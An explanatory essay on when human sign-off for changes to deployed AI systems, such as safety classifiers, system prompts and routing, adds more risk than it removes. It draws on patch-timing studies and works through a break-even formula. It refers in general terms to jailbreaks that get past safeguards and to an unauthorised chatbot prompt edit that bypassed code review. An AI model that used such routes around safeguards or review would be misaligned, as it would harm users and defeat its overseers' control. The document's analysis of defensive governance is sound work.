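# When Human Approval of AI System Changes Adds More Risk Than It Removes

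## What is changed in a live AI system, who approves it, and what waiting exposes

An approval gate is a rule that a change to a live system cannot take effect until a named person or body approves it. Software organisations used such gates long before anyone deployed a language model. AI companies now apply them to the models they run, the instructions those models receive and the filters around them. A gate can stop a harmful change, but it also delays repairs, leaving the faults in place until the fixes are approved.

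Suppose someone posts a jailbreak (a way of prompting a model that gets past its safeguards) on a public forum on a Friday evening. By noon on Saturday the company's engineers have a corrected safety classifier, a separate and usually smaller model that reads requests or answers and blocks dangerous ones. The new version blocks the posted jailbreak and passes the automated tests, but the manager who has to approve it is away until Monday. Until then, the jailbreak works for anyone who copies it. However, nobody knows on Saturday whether the new classifier will also block thousands of students asking for help with chemistry homework, a problem a reviewer might catch.

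How much those two days matter depends mostly on what people can do with the system in the meantime, and that depends on which part needs changing.

### The parts of a deployed system

The model's weights are the slowest part to change. These are the billions of numbers, learned in training, that produce its answers. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) reports that the company released five major updates in about a year to GPT-4o, then the main model in ChatGPT. Each involved further training, and often many small adjustments that engineers tested separately and then merged. When OpenAI withdrew the April 2025 update, the rollback (returning a live system to an earlier version) took about 24 hours because engineers wanted to keep the service stable and avoid introducing new faults.

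The system prompt contains the standing instructions that a deployed model receives before the user's message. It is ordinary text that an engineer can edit in minutes. In the same episode, OpenAI staff changed the prompt late on Sunday night as a quick remedy, then began the full rollback on Monday.

A change that is easy to undo can still stay in place for days because the problem takes time to find. On 16 April 2026 Anthropic added a line to the system prompt of Claude Code, its programming assistant, limiting the model to 25 words between tool calls and, for most tasks, 100 words in a final answer. Several weeks of internal testing had shown no loss of quality. According to Anthropic's *An update on recent Claude Code quality reports*, engineers later removed lines of the prompt one at a time, ran a broader set of evaluations and found a 3% drop on one of them. They removed the line on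 20 April, four days after it was added.

A safety classifier can be updated by changing its weights or, in some designs, by editing its prompt. Developers train traditional classifiers on thousands of labelled examples and must retrain them when the policy changes. OpenAI's *Introducing gpt-oss-safeguard* (2025) presents a classifier that instead reads a written policy each time it judges a piece of content, so developers can change the rules by editing the text. OpenAI reports that its internal version lets it update policies in production faster than it could by retraining. These classifiers need more computing power, however, and a traditional one trained on tens of thousands of good examples can still judge more accurately.

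Most classifiers produce a score, and the system refuses when that score exceeds a set number, the blocking threshold. In *Constitutional Classifiers++*, Cunningham, Wei and colleagues (2026) adjusted the threshold until a classifier refused 0.1% of the conversations in WildChat, a public collection of real chatbot exchanges. Lowering the threshold blocks more attacks but also more innocent requests. In the Friday case, engineers could lower it before a corrected classifier existed, but this would help only if the jailbreak left requests with scores not far below the old threshold. A jailbreak that makes a dangerous request look wholly innocent would still get through.

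Routing decides which model answers. When a classifier blocks a request to Claude Fable 5, one of Anthropic's most capable models, the system sends the request to a less capable model. OpenAI (2025) began sending conversations that show signs of acute distress to GPT-5 Instant instead of slower reasoning models. Routing can also change without a separate release. According to OpenAI's *GPT-5 System Card*, the GPT-5 router trains continuously on signals such as users switching models. Nobody can approve every version of such a router, so an approver can only accept the training procedure and set limits on the routing it may produce.

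For all five parts, undoing a change restores the system and nothing else. Whoever obtained a dangerous answer during the interval still has it.

### Measuring the wait

The exposure window is the time during which a known flaw remains unfixed in a live system. It covers diagnosis, building the fix, testing, approval and release, so the approval requirement accounts for only part of it. Slow approval matters more when the part being changed is quick to change. A two-hour approval is less than 1% of the window if engineers need two weeks to retrain a classifier, but a two-day approval is nearly all of it if they need ten minutes to edit a prompt.

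The opposing measure is the change failure rate, the share of changes that cause an incident or have to be undone. In *DORA’s software delivery performance metrics*, Harvey defines it as the share of deployments that require immediate intervention. (DORA is a long-running research programme on how organisations deliver software.) That definition captures crashes better than it captures failures in language models. The Claude Code line caused harm for four days without triggering an alarm, and a company that counts only emergencies would record few such failures. Review is worth the delay when it prevents more harm than the longer exposure window causes. Research on software patching has turned this comparison into a break-even formula.

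Engineers can learn about a change before everyone depends on it. In a staged rollout, they release it to a small share of users and widen the release only if measurements stay good. In a shadow deployment, the new version runs on live traffic but its outputs have no effect. Cunningham and colleagues tested their finished system this way and found that it flagged 0.05% of traffic, against 0.38% reported for the previous generation. In the Friday case, a day of shadow deployment would give a fair estimate of how many students the new classifier would turn away. During a staged rollout of the same fix, however, the jailbreak would keep working for every user the release had not yet reached.

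### Who signs

The lightest form of approval is peer review, in which a colleague of the author reads and approves the change, usually in the tool where the team keeps its code. A change board (often called a "change advisory board") consists of people outside the team, who may meet on a schedule and consider many changes at once. DORA treats both as ways to reduce the risk of changes and to satisfy regulators, who commonly require that someone other than the author approve each change.

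AI companies have added a safety sign-off by company leadership. Under OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework*, an internal Safety Advisory Group reviews evidence about a model's dangerous capabilities and safeguards and makes a recommendation to the company's leadership, which decides. The framework covers every frontier model OpenAI plans to release and any change in deployment conditions large enough that earlier safety reports no longer apply. It also covers incremental updates that bring an unexpectedly large gain in capability. Retraining a classifier to block a jailbreak would therefore not normally need this sign-off, but removing the classifier might.

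Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) gives the chief executive and a designated Responsible Scaling Officer the final decision on risk reports and the deployment plans that follow from them. If safeguards later depart from what a report described, the company commits to tracking and disclosing noteworthy changes, generally in a later report, which are issued every three to six months. For everyday changes to safeguards, this means disclosure after the fact. A small repair is therefore more likely to have to pass an ordinary engineering review than either of these high-level procedures.

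When the approver is an outside regulator, a company cannot put it on call at weekends as it could an approver of its own. In June 2026 the US Commerce Department placed export controls on Fable 5 and its less restricted sibling, Mythos 5, after reports of a jailbreak. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) records that a set of US organisations regained access to Mythos 5 only after the government approved it on 26 June.

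Each of these signatures records a person's decision that a change is good enough, based on test results and whatever else that person knows, whereas an automated test only runs the change against cases written beforehand. OpenAI describes its 2025 process as automated evaluations, hands-on checks by experts and a trial with a small number of users, followed by a separate decision to launch. A company can also let software release any change that passes its tests, with a cryptographic signature to prove where the change came from and how it was tested. People and tests can miss the same fault. In March 2026 Anthropic shipped a change to Claude Code with a bug that repeatedly discarded the model's earlier reasoning in sessions that had once sat idle for over an hour. Anthropic reports that the change passed multiple human and automated code reviews and several layers of testing, and that engineers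 then needed more than a week to find and confirm the cause.

Approving a change to the system also differs from approving a single action by an AI agent, as when a coding assistant asks its user for permission to delete a folder. That permission covers one action in one user's session, and waiting for it delays one task, whereas requiring approval for system changes affects every user at once.

### What state the system is in while a change waits

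A tightening change makes the system block or refuse more, and a loosening change makes it allow or do more. A restoring change returns it to an earlier version. The label has to be based on the measured effect, because intentions and appearances can mislead. In February 2025 an employee of xAI, Elon Musk's AI company, added an instruction to the system prompt of its chatbot, Grok, to ignore sources that accuse Musk or Donald Trump of spreading misinformation. The instruction looked like a restriction, but it slanted the answers. A company that let through every change its author called a tightening, without review, would have let this one through.

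Delay does the most obvious harm when a tightening change awaits approval while a flawed system keeps running, as in the Friday case. How much harm it does depends on the flaw. Anthropic has drafted a severity scale for cybersecurity jailbreaks, from CJS-0 to CJS-4. It scores how far a jailbreak takes an attacker beyond existing tools, how many kinds of task it works for, how little effort it takes and how easily an attacker can get hold of it. A jailbreak on a public forum gets the full score for availability, but if it provides nothing that other tools don't, it scores zero on the first component and is rated CJS-0 overall, however many people have copied it. For the most severe class, Anthropic has said it will begin deploying preliminary mitigations as soon as it confirms the severity.

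While a change that loosens a safeguard waits, the system usually stays restricted. Anthropic launched Fable 5 with a classifier that blocked almost all biology questions and diverted them to a weaker model. According to Anthropic's *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (2026), staff spent several weeks rewriting the classifier's rules, consulted experts inside and outside the company, retrained the classifier and checked that it still caught dangerous requests. In the company's tests, the new version cut biology-related diversions by about 85%. During those weeks, people with questions about their lab results got a less capable model, which is a real loss, but the wait gave attackers nothing new. Had Anthropic rushed and got the rules wrong, the new classifier could have let through the dangerous requests that the broad block was meant to stop.

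Engineers can also restrict a system on purpose while they work on a proper fix. Anthropic (2026) describes such a measure in a plan from October 2024 that remains on its policy page. If staff could not patch a jailbreak immediately, they would adjust the model's prompting to reinforce its safety constraints. This stopgap also changes the live system, so if every change needs approval, it has to wait in the same queue as the repair.

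The remaining possibility is that the system is switched off. Anthropic suspended Fable 5 for everyone from 12 June to 1 July 2026 in response to the export controls, because it could not verify its users' nationality in real time. During the suspension, no one could exploit a flaw in the model, but users were left without the service. *Governing Jailbreak Incidents* (2026), from the Washington think tank CNAS, describes a range of responses that starts with patching the jailbreak, moves to limiting access to users with verified identities, and ends with a shutdown.

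A rollback seems the easiest kind of change to approve when the latest update caused the problem, because the earlier version has a track record. But if the latest update fixed a flaw, rolling it back reopens that flaw, possibly after attackers have learned of it.

### Why have a gate, and the objection from delay

The most obvious reason for an approval gate is that a second person may see what the author missed. Another is separation of duties. If the author of a change cannot also approve it, no one person controls the whole path from idea to live system. The Grok instruction of February 2025 was added without such a rule in place. An xAI co-founder said the employee had thought the change would help and had made it without asking anyone at the company to confirm it (Fortune, 2025). The company reversed it after outsiders, who could read the published prompt, pointed it out.

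That employee apparently meant well. An approval gate also has to stop people who do not, which requires technical enforcement. After another unauthorised change to Grok's prompt in May 2025, xAI acknowledged, in a statement that VentureBeat reproduced, that someone had circumvented its existing code review for prompt changes. Anthropic's 2024 plans for protecting its model weights combined mandatory code review with a requirement that more than one person authorise access. A signature also creates accountability by identifying who accepted the risk. That person has a reason to look carefully, and a board, a court or the public has someone to question afterwards.

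The objection is that all of this takes time, and the delay can add risk. While a change that tightens safeguards waits for approval, the system stays exposed for longer. DORA adds that when approval is slow, teams save up their changes and release them in larger batches, which are more likely to go wrong. Reviewers far from the work may also fail to understand what they are approving, and a process that treats all changes alike spreads their attention equally over trivial and dangerous ones. DORA advises making the regular process fast and reliable enough to handle emergency changes too. In the Friday case, that would mean having a reviewer with authority to approve the change on Saturday, or agreeing beforehand which repairs can go out without new approval.

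## Two studies of the best time to install a patch, and the break-even they imply

Beattie, Arnold and colleagues (2002), in *Timing the Application of Security Patches for Optimal Uptime*, set out to calculate how long system administrators should wait before installing a patch (a vendor's repair for a flaw in its software). They did so because they could find no objective measure of how often patches go wrong. A faulty patch may bring down the server, but an attacker may break in through the flaw while the administrator waits to find out whether the patch is safe.

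### Two risk curves

The risk from a faulty patch falls as the patch ages. Other people install it, some of them run into trouble, and the vendor withdraws or replaces it. If a month passes without complaints, the patch is probably safe. Over the same month, the risk of attack rises because more attackers learn of the flaw it fixes and share scripts that exploit it.

Beattie and colleagues turn this into a rule. The expected cost of patching on day t is the chance that the patch proves faulty, multiplied by the expense of recovering from it, plus the labour of installing it. The expected cost of staying unpatched is the chance of a breach, which grows with t, multiplied by the expense of recovering from one. The administrator should patch on the first day when the cost of patching is no higher than the cost of staying unpatched. If installation costs next to nothing, and a breach takes C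 times as much work to clean up as a bad patch, the rule shrinks to:

chance of a faulty patch at day t ≤ C × chance of a breach at day t

The paper counts every expense in administrators' working time, so both sides have the same unit.

It also says that the point where the curves cross minimises the total risk, which is true only for curves of certain shapes. The total, which is the sum of the two expected losses, is lowest when another day of waiting would add as much attack risk as it would remove in faulty-patch risk. Suppose the expected loss from a faulty patch has fallen to 5 and levelled off, while the expected loss from an attack is 1 and climbing. The curves haven't crossed, but an administrator who waits until they do takes on more attack risk and learns nothing more about the patch.

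### Where 10 and 30 days came from

To draw the faulty-patch curve, the team examined 136 entries from 1999 to 2001 in the Common Vulnerabilities and Exposures list, a public catalogue of software flaws. Of these, 24 had no patch to judge. Vendors revised or withdrew 20 of the 112 patches for the rest, about 18%. In *Microsoft and Security*, a 2004 mailing-list post, Shostack, a co-author of the study, summarized this as about one patch in six and added that the team had not examined how severe the faults were. One of the 20 was a Microsoft patch that did no harm for four months, until the company released a larger update that conflicted with it. The team counted the patch as bad from its first day.

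Faults were reported a median of 17.5 days and a mean of 64 days after a patch's release, with one reported at 500 days. The team plotted how many problems vendors had resolved by each day after release. The curve bent at about day 10 and again at about day 30, the paper's "ideal times" for patching. After each bend, an extra day of waiting exposed fewer bad patches than before.

The paper has no curve for the risk of attack. Incident reports could not supply one, because many victims never reported a break-in and nobody knew how many vulnerable machines there were. The paper recommends that administrators estimate their own chance of a breach, and offers the two bends as a guide for those who can't. The bends show where further waiting starts to bring less benefit, whatever attackers are doing, so neither marks a day on which the two risks balance. They are also based on only 20 faulty patches,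 and the paper acknowledges that more data would be needed to rule out chance. An administrator who waited ten days would still have installed at least half of those 20 before anyone announced a problem.

In the model, immediate patching suits sites that face a high risk of attack and have the staff to test patches themselves.

### What has changed since 2002

Some organisations can no longer wait ten days to install certain patches. In June, CISA (2026), the US government's cybersecurity agency, ordered federal agencies to repair high-risk flaws quickly and put off low-risk ones. The deadlines run from 3 to 60 days depending on the flaw, according to Inside Privacy's *CISA Releases Binding Operational Directive on Prioritizing Security Updates Based on Risk*. CISA warned that attackers' use of AI may shorten the time between a patch and the first attacks.

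Later estimates of how often repairs go wrong vary with what researchers count. *A Large-Scale Empirical Study of Security Patches* (Li and Paxson, 2017) examined more than 4,000 fixes in 682 open-source projects and found that nearly 5% harmed the software and 7% did not fully close the hole. Both figures are lower than the 18% from 2002, but they describe changes to source code, whereas the 2002 figure describes patches that vendors had shipped and then revised. Repairs written by language models can fail much more often. 1Password's *How information quality impacts LLMs' ability to patch complex, novel vulnerabilities* (2026) reports that only 26% of model-written patches closed the flaw without opening another or wrongly changing the application. The researchers had chosen hard, unfamiliar flaws and given the models partly wrong information.

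For AI companies, the bigger difference is who does the testing. An administrator in 2002 learned by waiting because strangers were already running the same patch. Beattie and colleagues admit in a footnote that their advice would work much less well if everyone followed it. Commenting on the Linux news site LWN's 2002 report, *When should one apply security patches?*, readers complained more sharply that people who wait benefit by leaving the risk to those who install first.

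When a company changes its own safety classifier, no one outside the company has already tried the change. A fix that sits in a manager's inbox from Friday to Monday is therefore no less risky on Monday, unless someone has examined it or run it on live traffic in the meantime. The risk of attack still rises during the wait, as it did in 2002.

### Waiting one month or three

Twenty years later, Di Tizio, Armellini and Massacci (2022) measured something close to the missing curve in *Software Updates Strategies*. Their dataset covers 350 campaigns by 86 advanced persistent threats, a loose term for capable groups, often linked to governments, that pursue their targets over long periods. They compared recorded campaigns with the update schedules of hypothetical firms running five software products, then worked out which firms the attackers would have broken into.

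If attacked, a firm that installed every update immediately would have been compromised 22.2% of the time, since some attacks come before any patch exists. The figure rose to 58.3% for a firm that waited one month and 72.2% for one that waited three. The paper compares these results using odds, the chance of being compromised divided by the chance of escaping, which were 4.9 times as high after a one-month wait and 9.1 times as high after three months. The probability of compromise rose only 2.6-fold after a one-month wait, so reading "4.9 times the odds" as 4.9 times the risk would overstate the effect.

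The first month of delay added 36 percentage points and the next two months together added 14, so a day of delay in the first month added about five times as much as a later one. But the team could date campaigns only to the month, so the results are little help in judging whether a two-hour approval is safer than a two-week one, and most approval gates operate in that range.

The study's best-known finding is that a firm could install only the versions that fixed publicly known vulnerabilities, 12% of all updates, and have about the same odds of compromise as a firm that installs every update late. It does not show that the selective firm would be as safe as one that installs every update immediately. The selective firm also avoids testing the other 88% and any faults those updates would have introduced. An AI company could similarly review fewer changes and get through security repairs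 faster.

Massacci and Di Tizio went further in a January 2023 column in Communications of the ACM, *Are Software Updates Useless against Advanced Persistent Threats?*, which disputed the standard advice to keep software up to date. A reply in the same magazine, *Updates, Threats, and Risk Management* (2023), objected that the study compares immediate updating only with delays of a month or more, although many organisations now update weekly or daily. Its example is Ikea, which tested a patch for Shellshock, a severe flaw, and installed it on 3,500 servers in under three hours. The reply adds that a patch can stop an intruder who got in by other means and needs a flaw to go further. The study's own figures support the reply on speed, since a one-month delay raised the chance of compromise from under a quarter to over a half. But Ikea is a single case, and it had prepared unusually well, with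 standardised servers and an accurate inventory.

Any study that tests new schedules against old attacks has another problem, because attackers may respond to the new schedule. If they learn that most firms skip certain updates, they have a reason to work on the flaws those updates would have closed. Jiang, Oo and colleagues (2025), in *When Replay Misranks Vulnerability Patching Rules*, simulated this with an attacker who sees the defenders' rule before choosing which exploits to develop. When they replayed attacks recorded under the old rule, repairing flaws already known to be exploited led to smaller losses than repairing by severity score, by 3.0% of the baseline loss. Once the attacker could respond, repairing by score did better by 4.7%. The ranking reversed at a middling cost of developing exploits, but not at a lower or a higher one. Because the data are synthetic, they show that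 a ranking can reverse but not how often it does. The same problem could affect the 12% finding if many firms act on it. The finding that delay is harmful seems safer, because leaving a known flaw open for longer gives attackers more reason to exploit it.

### The break-even for an approval gate

The comparison between the benefit and harm of waiting also applies to an approval gate, except that the benefit comes all at once, when the reviewer decides, while the harm builds up daily until then.

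Let p be the chance that a change is harmful. Sign-off catches a share r of the harmful changes, counting only those that automated tests miss, because the tests would have stopped the others anyway. If a harmful change that goes live costs B, sign-off saves p × r × B on average. Let h be the loss per day while the flaw stays open, and D the number of days that approval adds. The gate then pays when

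p × r × B > h × D

and the longest delay it can justify is p × r × B ÷ h. The figures in this table are invented, and the unit of loss is arbitrary.

| Invented case | p | r | B | h per day | Break-even delay |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tightening change, released to everyone | 2% | 30% | 100 | 1 | 0.6 days (about 14 hours) |
| The same change in a staged rollout | 2% | 30% | 5 | 1 | 0.03 days (about 43 minutes) |
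| Loosening change | 5% | 50% | 1,000 | 0.5 | 50 days |

On the first row's numbers, waiting from Saturday to Monday for the manager's review adds 2 units of risk, and the review removes 0.6. If a colleague gave the same review within an hour, the wait would add about 0.04. A company in this position should therefore look for a faster reviewer before it considers dropping the review.

In the second row, a staged rollout limits the harm a bad change can do before engineers undo it. Sign-off can then prevent little further harm, so even a delay the length of a long lunch break adds more risk than sign-off removes. The rollout itself adds the same exposure with or without sign-off.

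For the loosening change, by contrast, h is the loss to people the system needlessly refuses, which may be modest, while B includes dangerous answers that nobody can take back. Seven weeks of review could therefore be worth it. A single rule for all changes would be far too slow for the first row or far too lax for the third.

D is easier to measure than the other quantities. A review that runs alongside testing and finishes first adds no delay, so its D is zero. *Uplifted Attackers, Human Defenders* (2025) advises organisations to measure how long patches take to reach every machine, and to ask which deployment safeguards are critical and which come from bureaucratic inertia. A safeguard kept only out of inertia has an r close to zero. For example, a reviewer who only confirms that the tests passed catches nothing the tests missed, so even a short delay for that review isn't justified. The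 evidence on change boards addresses how much real reviewers catch.

A high p strengthens the case for the gate. If a language model wrote the fix and p were 50%, with the first row's other numbers unchanged, the break-even would rise from 14 hours to 15 days. That is a reason not to rush out a model-written repair on the basis of a few automated tests, even in an emergency. However, some of those bad patches would only fail to close the hole, and delaying them would do no harm.

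### Where the formula misleads

The formula treats p as a fixed property of the change, but a slow gate can raise p by leading to the larger batches that DORA warns about. Li and Paxson cite an earlier study of two software projects in which larger updates more often needed a follow-up fix. Putting the higher p into the formula makes the gate look better because the reviewer has more harmful changes to catch, even though the gate helped create them. The right comparison is between the harm that gets through with the gate and the harm that would occur without it.

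Suppose, for simplicity, that the automated tests catch none of the harmful changes. Without the gate, 2% of changes do harm. The gate makes batches larger, which raises the harmful share to 2.5%, and a reviewer who catches 30% of those changes reduces it to 1.75%. The gate therefore lowers the share by a quarter of a percentage point, and the break-even in the first row falls from 14 hours to 6. If larger batches raised the share to 2.9%, the gate would do more harm than good even with instant approval.

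Reviewers also send back good changes. If one good fix in ten goes back to its author and takes another five days, the average wait grows by about 12 hours, which alone uses up most of the 14 hours in the first row.

The losses may fall on different people. When a new classifier refuses thousands of harmless requests, the company hears about it and the person who signed may get the blame. The victims of a jailbreak may never learn where their attacker got help. If only a tenth of h reaches the company, its private break-even in the first row is six days, ten times the figure for everyone together. A manager who waits until Monday may therefore be acting in the company's interest while leaving everyone else worse off. The bias can also run the other way. Jiang and colleagues cite a model in which one organisation's defences redirect the attacker to another, in which case a fast repair protects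 the company more than the public. The kinds of loss differ too. Ioannidis, Pym and Williams model patches as shocks to both confidentiality and availability, and an organisation has to decide how much of one it would give up for the other before it can put B and h in the same unit.

A rare catastrophe can make up most of B. Suppose that, in the first row, one harmful change in a thousand does a million units of harm instead of 100. The average B is then about 1,100, and the break-even rises to 6.6 days. Only about one in 50,000 of all changes would be catastrophic, so a company's records would almost certainly contain no example, and a gate that looked wasteful for years could still be worth having. This is probably the best argument for slow sign-off on powerful systems. It works only if the reviewer would recognise the catastrophic change, because r has to be the chance of catching that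 change, not ordinary mistakes. The same reasoning applies to h, because an open flaw may do little harm on most days and an enormous amount on one.

That leaves h, which companies seldom know. Even for ordinary software, the basic dates are often missing or unreliable. Bonhomme and Dulaunoy (2026), in *Exploited Before It Was Fixed?*, gathered public records on 3,758 flaws with evidence of exploitation and found dated evidence of a patch for only 15.7%. Nearly two-thirds of the exploitation dates were the day a catalogue listed the flaw, which may be years after the attacks began. Even with better dates, a company would still need to know how many attacks succeed and how much damage each one does to work out the loss per day. The loss can also continue after the fix, because a patch generally doesn't remove an intruder who is already inside, as HSToday's *CISA Issues New Directive* notes.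 An AI company can search its logs for requests that match a jailbreak, but it can't see what people did with the answers.

Because h is so uncertain, it helps to solve the formula for the h at which sign-off breaks even. In the Friday case, sign-off prevents 0.6 units of harm and takes two days, so it breaks even if the open flaw does 0.3 units of harm a day. The engineer who wants to release on Saturday need only judge whether the true figure is above or below 0.3. For a jailbreak that produces nothing beyond what a search engine would find, it is probably below, and the fix can wait for the manager. If the jailbreak gives working help with an attack and people are already copying it, two days is too long to wait.

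## How fast software flaws are attacked and how slowly they are patched

For ordinary software, security companies regularly publish counts of attacks and repairs, which give a rough idea of how much risk an open flaw adds each day. Three sets of figures from 2026 are often cited in arguments about patching speed. They come from Mandiant, Google's incident-response business; VulnCheck, a company that collects evidence of attacks; and the telecoms company Verizon. Each publisher measures from a different event and counts a different set of flaws, so the figures can mislead when read side by side. They seem to show that attackers strike a week before the patch and defenders finish patching six weeks after it.

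### When attacks begin

Time-to-exploit is the time from a patch's release to the first known attack on the flaw, and it is negative when the attack comes first. *M-Trends 2026* gives an estimated mean of minus 7 days (Kutscher, 2026). Kutscher, who heads Mandiant's consulting arm, takes this to mean that attackers routinely exploit flaws before a patch exists.

A mean time-to-exploit doesn't show how often attacks come before the patch. Suppose attackers first use nine flaws five days after the patch and a tenth 115 days before it. The mean is minus 7 days, although the patch came first in nine cases out of ten. The mean also doesn't measure how likely a flaw is to be attacked, because a flaw that nobody attacks has no time-to-exploit to include.

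VulnCheck publishes a fuller breakdown, but it measures from the day a flaw appears in the public CVE catalogue, which it treats as the day defenders learn of the flaw. Its *State of Exploitation 2026* (2026) covers 884 flaws for which the first evidence of an attack emerged during 2025. In 28.96% of cases, the attack came on or before the day of publication, up from 23.6% in 2024. Garrity (2026) found in *State of Exploitation 1H-2026* that this share fell to 23.43% in the first half of 2026, while the median time from publication to known attack dropped from 120 days to 80. The median therefore supports the claim that attackers are speeding up, while the share supports the opposite.

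The full set of 495 flaws, from VulnCheck's *State of Exploitation 1H 2026* (2026), looks like this when grouped into four bands.

| First evidence of attack, counted from publication | Flaws | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Same day or earlier | 116 | 23% |
| 1 to 31 days later | 75 | 15% |
| 32 days to a year later | 156 | 32% |
| More than a year later | 148 | 30% |

An organisation that installs every patch a month after publication would have patched 304 of these flaws (61%) before the first known attack. For another 116, even installing the patch the day after publication would have been too late. For the remaining 75 (15%), a quick sign-off could have put the patch in place before the first attack, whereas a month's wait would have been too late.

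These bands are rough because exploitation dates are often unreliable, as Bonhomme and Dulaunoy found, and an attack may go unnoticed for months. Some flaws in the top row are also not zero-days (flaws that attackers use before a patch exists), despite Infosecurity Magazine's headline, *Zero-Day Exploits Surge, Nearly 30% of Flaws Attacked Before Disclosure*. Garrity told the magazine that attackers had used some flaws after the vendor announced them in a public advisory but before the CVE entry appeared. A defender who read the advisory could have patched in time.

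For any given organization, the first known attack on a flaw is usually on someone else. When that attack comes before the patch, even the fastest approval process could not have saved the first victims, but approving the patch quickly can still protect everyone the attackers have not yet reached. In the campaigns that Di Tizio, Armellini and Massacci studied, firms that updated at once fared much better than firms that waited a month, even though some attacks came before any patch. However, intruders who got in before the patch can remain after it is installed. In the break-ins Mandiant investigated in 2025, intruders had been inside for a median of 14 days before anyone noticed, according to Kutscher, and for a median of 122 days in espionage cases.

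### How few flaws anyone attacks

Attackers have exploited every flaw in the table, but most flaws are not known to have been exploited. Garrity found that the number of flaws newly known to be exploited in the first half of 2026 was 1.4% of the number published in the same six months, down from a peak of 2.7% in late 2023.

The 1.4% compares the 495 flaws newly exploited in those six months with all the flaws published in the same period, so it doesn't measure the chance that attackers will use a given new flaw. At least 148 of the 495 had been public for over a year, so they can't be among the flaws published in those six months. Attackers will also start using some of 2026's flaws only in 2027 or later, so the 495 doesn't include them. The ratio also falls whenever researchers find flaws faster, even if attackers do as much as before. Between the second half of 2025 and the first half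 of 2026, the number of published flaws grew by 45% and the number of newly exploited ones by 10%.

Even if the true chance were three times as high, delay would be harmless for the great majority of flaws. At that rate, an approval rule that holds up 100 patches for a month would expose the organisation to a known attack method in perhaps four or five cases, and one of those could do more harm than all the faulty patches the rule ever stopped would have done. The average is therefore a poor guide to how much harm an approval rule does. The organisation needs to know whether its staff can identify the few dangerous flaws early enough to prioritise their patches.

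### How long repairs take

Verizon's *2026 Data Breach Investigations Report* (2026) found that in 2025 organisations fully fixed only 26% of the flaws on CISA's list of known exploited vulnerabilities, down from 38% the year before. The median time to fix one completely rose from 32 days to 43. CyberScoop, a security news site, reports that the data cover more than 13,000 organisations and that the time is measured from when the organisation detects the flaw.

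The Center for Internet Security's *Security Stagflation* wrongly calls the 43 days a mean. A few flaws left open for years would pull a mean far above the typical case, so readers who took the figure for a mean would think most repairs went faster than they did. CISA officials have also quoted the 43 days and the 26%, crediting Verizon, and readers could easily mistake these figures for a finding about federal agencies.

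The median of 43 days presumably covers only the flaws that organisations finished fixing. If it covered every listed flaw, half would have been fixed within 43 days, but organisations completely fixed only about a quarter. The typical wait for a listed flaw, counting those still open, is therefore probably longer than 43 days.

*Inside the 2026 Verizon DBIR* (Abbasi, 2026) reports a much smaller number, a median of 9 days from detection to closure, unchanged from earlier years. Abbasi works for Qualys, which scans customers' machines for flaws and supplies data to Verizon, and counts instances, meaning one flaw on one machine. An organisation can patch most of its machines in nine days and still need six weeks to reach the last of them. Counted from the day CISA lists a flaw, 35% of instances were still open after four weeks in 2025, up from 27% in 2024, and 9% looked likely to stay open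 indefinitely.

Abbasi blames the volume of flaws. The number of instances in the Qualys data rose from 68.7 million to 527.3 million in four years, and although organisations closed more of them in 2025 than in any earlier year, they fell further behind. Some of that growth could reflect Qualys scanning more machines, but Verizon also found that the median organisation had about 50% more listed flaws to deal with than a year earlier.

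Readers should be careful about using Abbasi's paraphrase of Verizon in arguments about approval gates. Verizon suggested that the data might show a "speed of light" for repair, a limit that organisations can't exceed. Abbasi paraphrases this as a limit on any process bound by human triage, change windows and approval gates, and Qualys sells the automated alternative. The Verizon passage quoted in runZero's *Beyond bugs* is more modest and doesn't mention approval. It reports that the best organisations fix 30% to 40% of listed instances in the first week, and concludes that they have to choose well which ones to fix.

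| Figure | Publisher | What it measures |
|---|---|---|
| −7 days | Mandiant (Kutscher) | Mean, from patch to first known attack |
| 80 days | VulnCheck (Garrity) | Median, from CVE publication to first known attack |
| 43 days | Verizon | Median, from detection to complete repair across an organisation |
| 9 days | Qualys (Abbasi) | Median, from detection to closure on one machine |

Subtracting one row from another would be misleading. For instance, a claim that attackers have a 50-day head start would combine a mean for one set of flaws with a median for another.

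### How much of the delay is approval

None of these figures separates the wait for approval from the rest of the delay. *Why, How and Where of Delays in Software Security Patch Management* (Dissanayake, Zahedi and colleagues, 2022) comes closest. It studied an Australian state health agency and the American multinational paid to patch the agency's 1,500 servers. Staff from both met every two weeks and recorded each patching task in a spreadsheet, with dated notes on what was holding it up. The researchers analysed entries from October 2016 to May 2021 and sat in on 66 meetings.

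The spreadsheets held 268 tasks, of which staff had closed 232. The researchers excluded 43 of the closed tasks because they were duplicates, lacked dates or had nothing to do with patching. Of the remaining 189, 132 (about 70%) missed the agency's own time limits, such as one week for testing a patch and two weeks for deploying it.

Most late tasks had more than one cause. The team found 417 causes and sorted them into nine categories. The last column lists the approval waits included in the category descriptions.

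| Cause of delay | Share | Approval waits it includes |
|---|---|---|
| Poor coordination between teams, customers and vendors | 24.9% | Decisions passing through several teams; customers' consent to deployment |
| Late information or other input | 16.8% | – |
| Complexity of the patches | 13.7% | – |
| Work that needed human expertise | 13.4% | – |
| Too few staff, too little equipment or time | 9.6% | – |
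| Organisational rules and schedules | 7.4% | Management's approval of monthly schedules and process changes |
| Limits on downtime | 6.0% | Customers' consent to a different maintenance window |
| Limitations of tools | 4.6% | – |
| Poor planning or execution | 3.6% | – |

The three categories that include approval waits add up to about 38%. Each also includes other delays, such as missed emails, holidays and extra reboots, so approval probably accounts for well under 38% of the causes. The counts don't allow a more exact figure. Counting only the 7.4% for organisational rules would understate approval's share, because it leaves out customers, whose slowness to approve deployments was a dominant reason for delays involving outside parties.

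Counting how often each cause delayed a patch also doesn't measure how long the delays lasted. In one case, staff asked to move a server's maintenance window because backups were slowing down the patching. On 10 May 2019 they were checking whether the business had approved, and on 14 June they still had no reply. In another, an upgrade to Internet Explorer that should have taken a week took 11 months. The quote for the work went to a team for approval on 7 September 2018, and six weeks later nobody had confirmed a decision. The task stayed open for another seven months after that.

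Of the delays, 54% arose during deployment, when staff had to restart servers that hospitals were using. Approval was also most valuable at this stage. One participant explained that even with approval, staff always phoned the ambulance service before patching to avoid shutting down a system in the middle of an operation. The person who answered could tell them whether an operation was under way, which they could not learn from testing the patch.

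Dissanayake and colleagues looked for causes of delay only in tasks that ran late. If the punctual tasks went through the same approvals, approval was less of an obstacle than the table suggests. The researchers also warn that delays from higher management may not arise in a small or flat organisation. Still, the study gives little support to the idea that removing sign-off alone would cut patching times to a few days, because most of the causes of delay in these two organisations would have remained.

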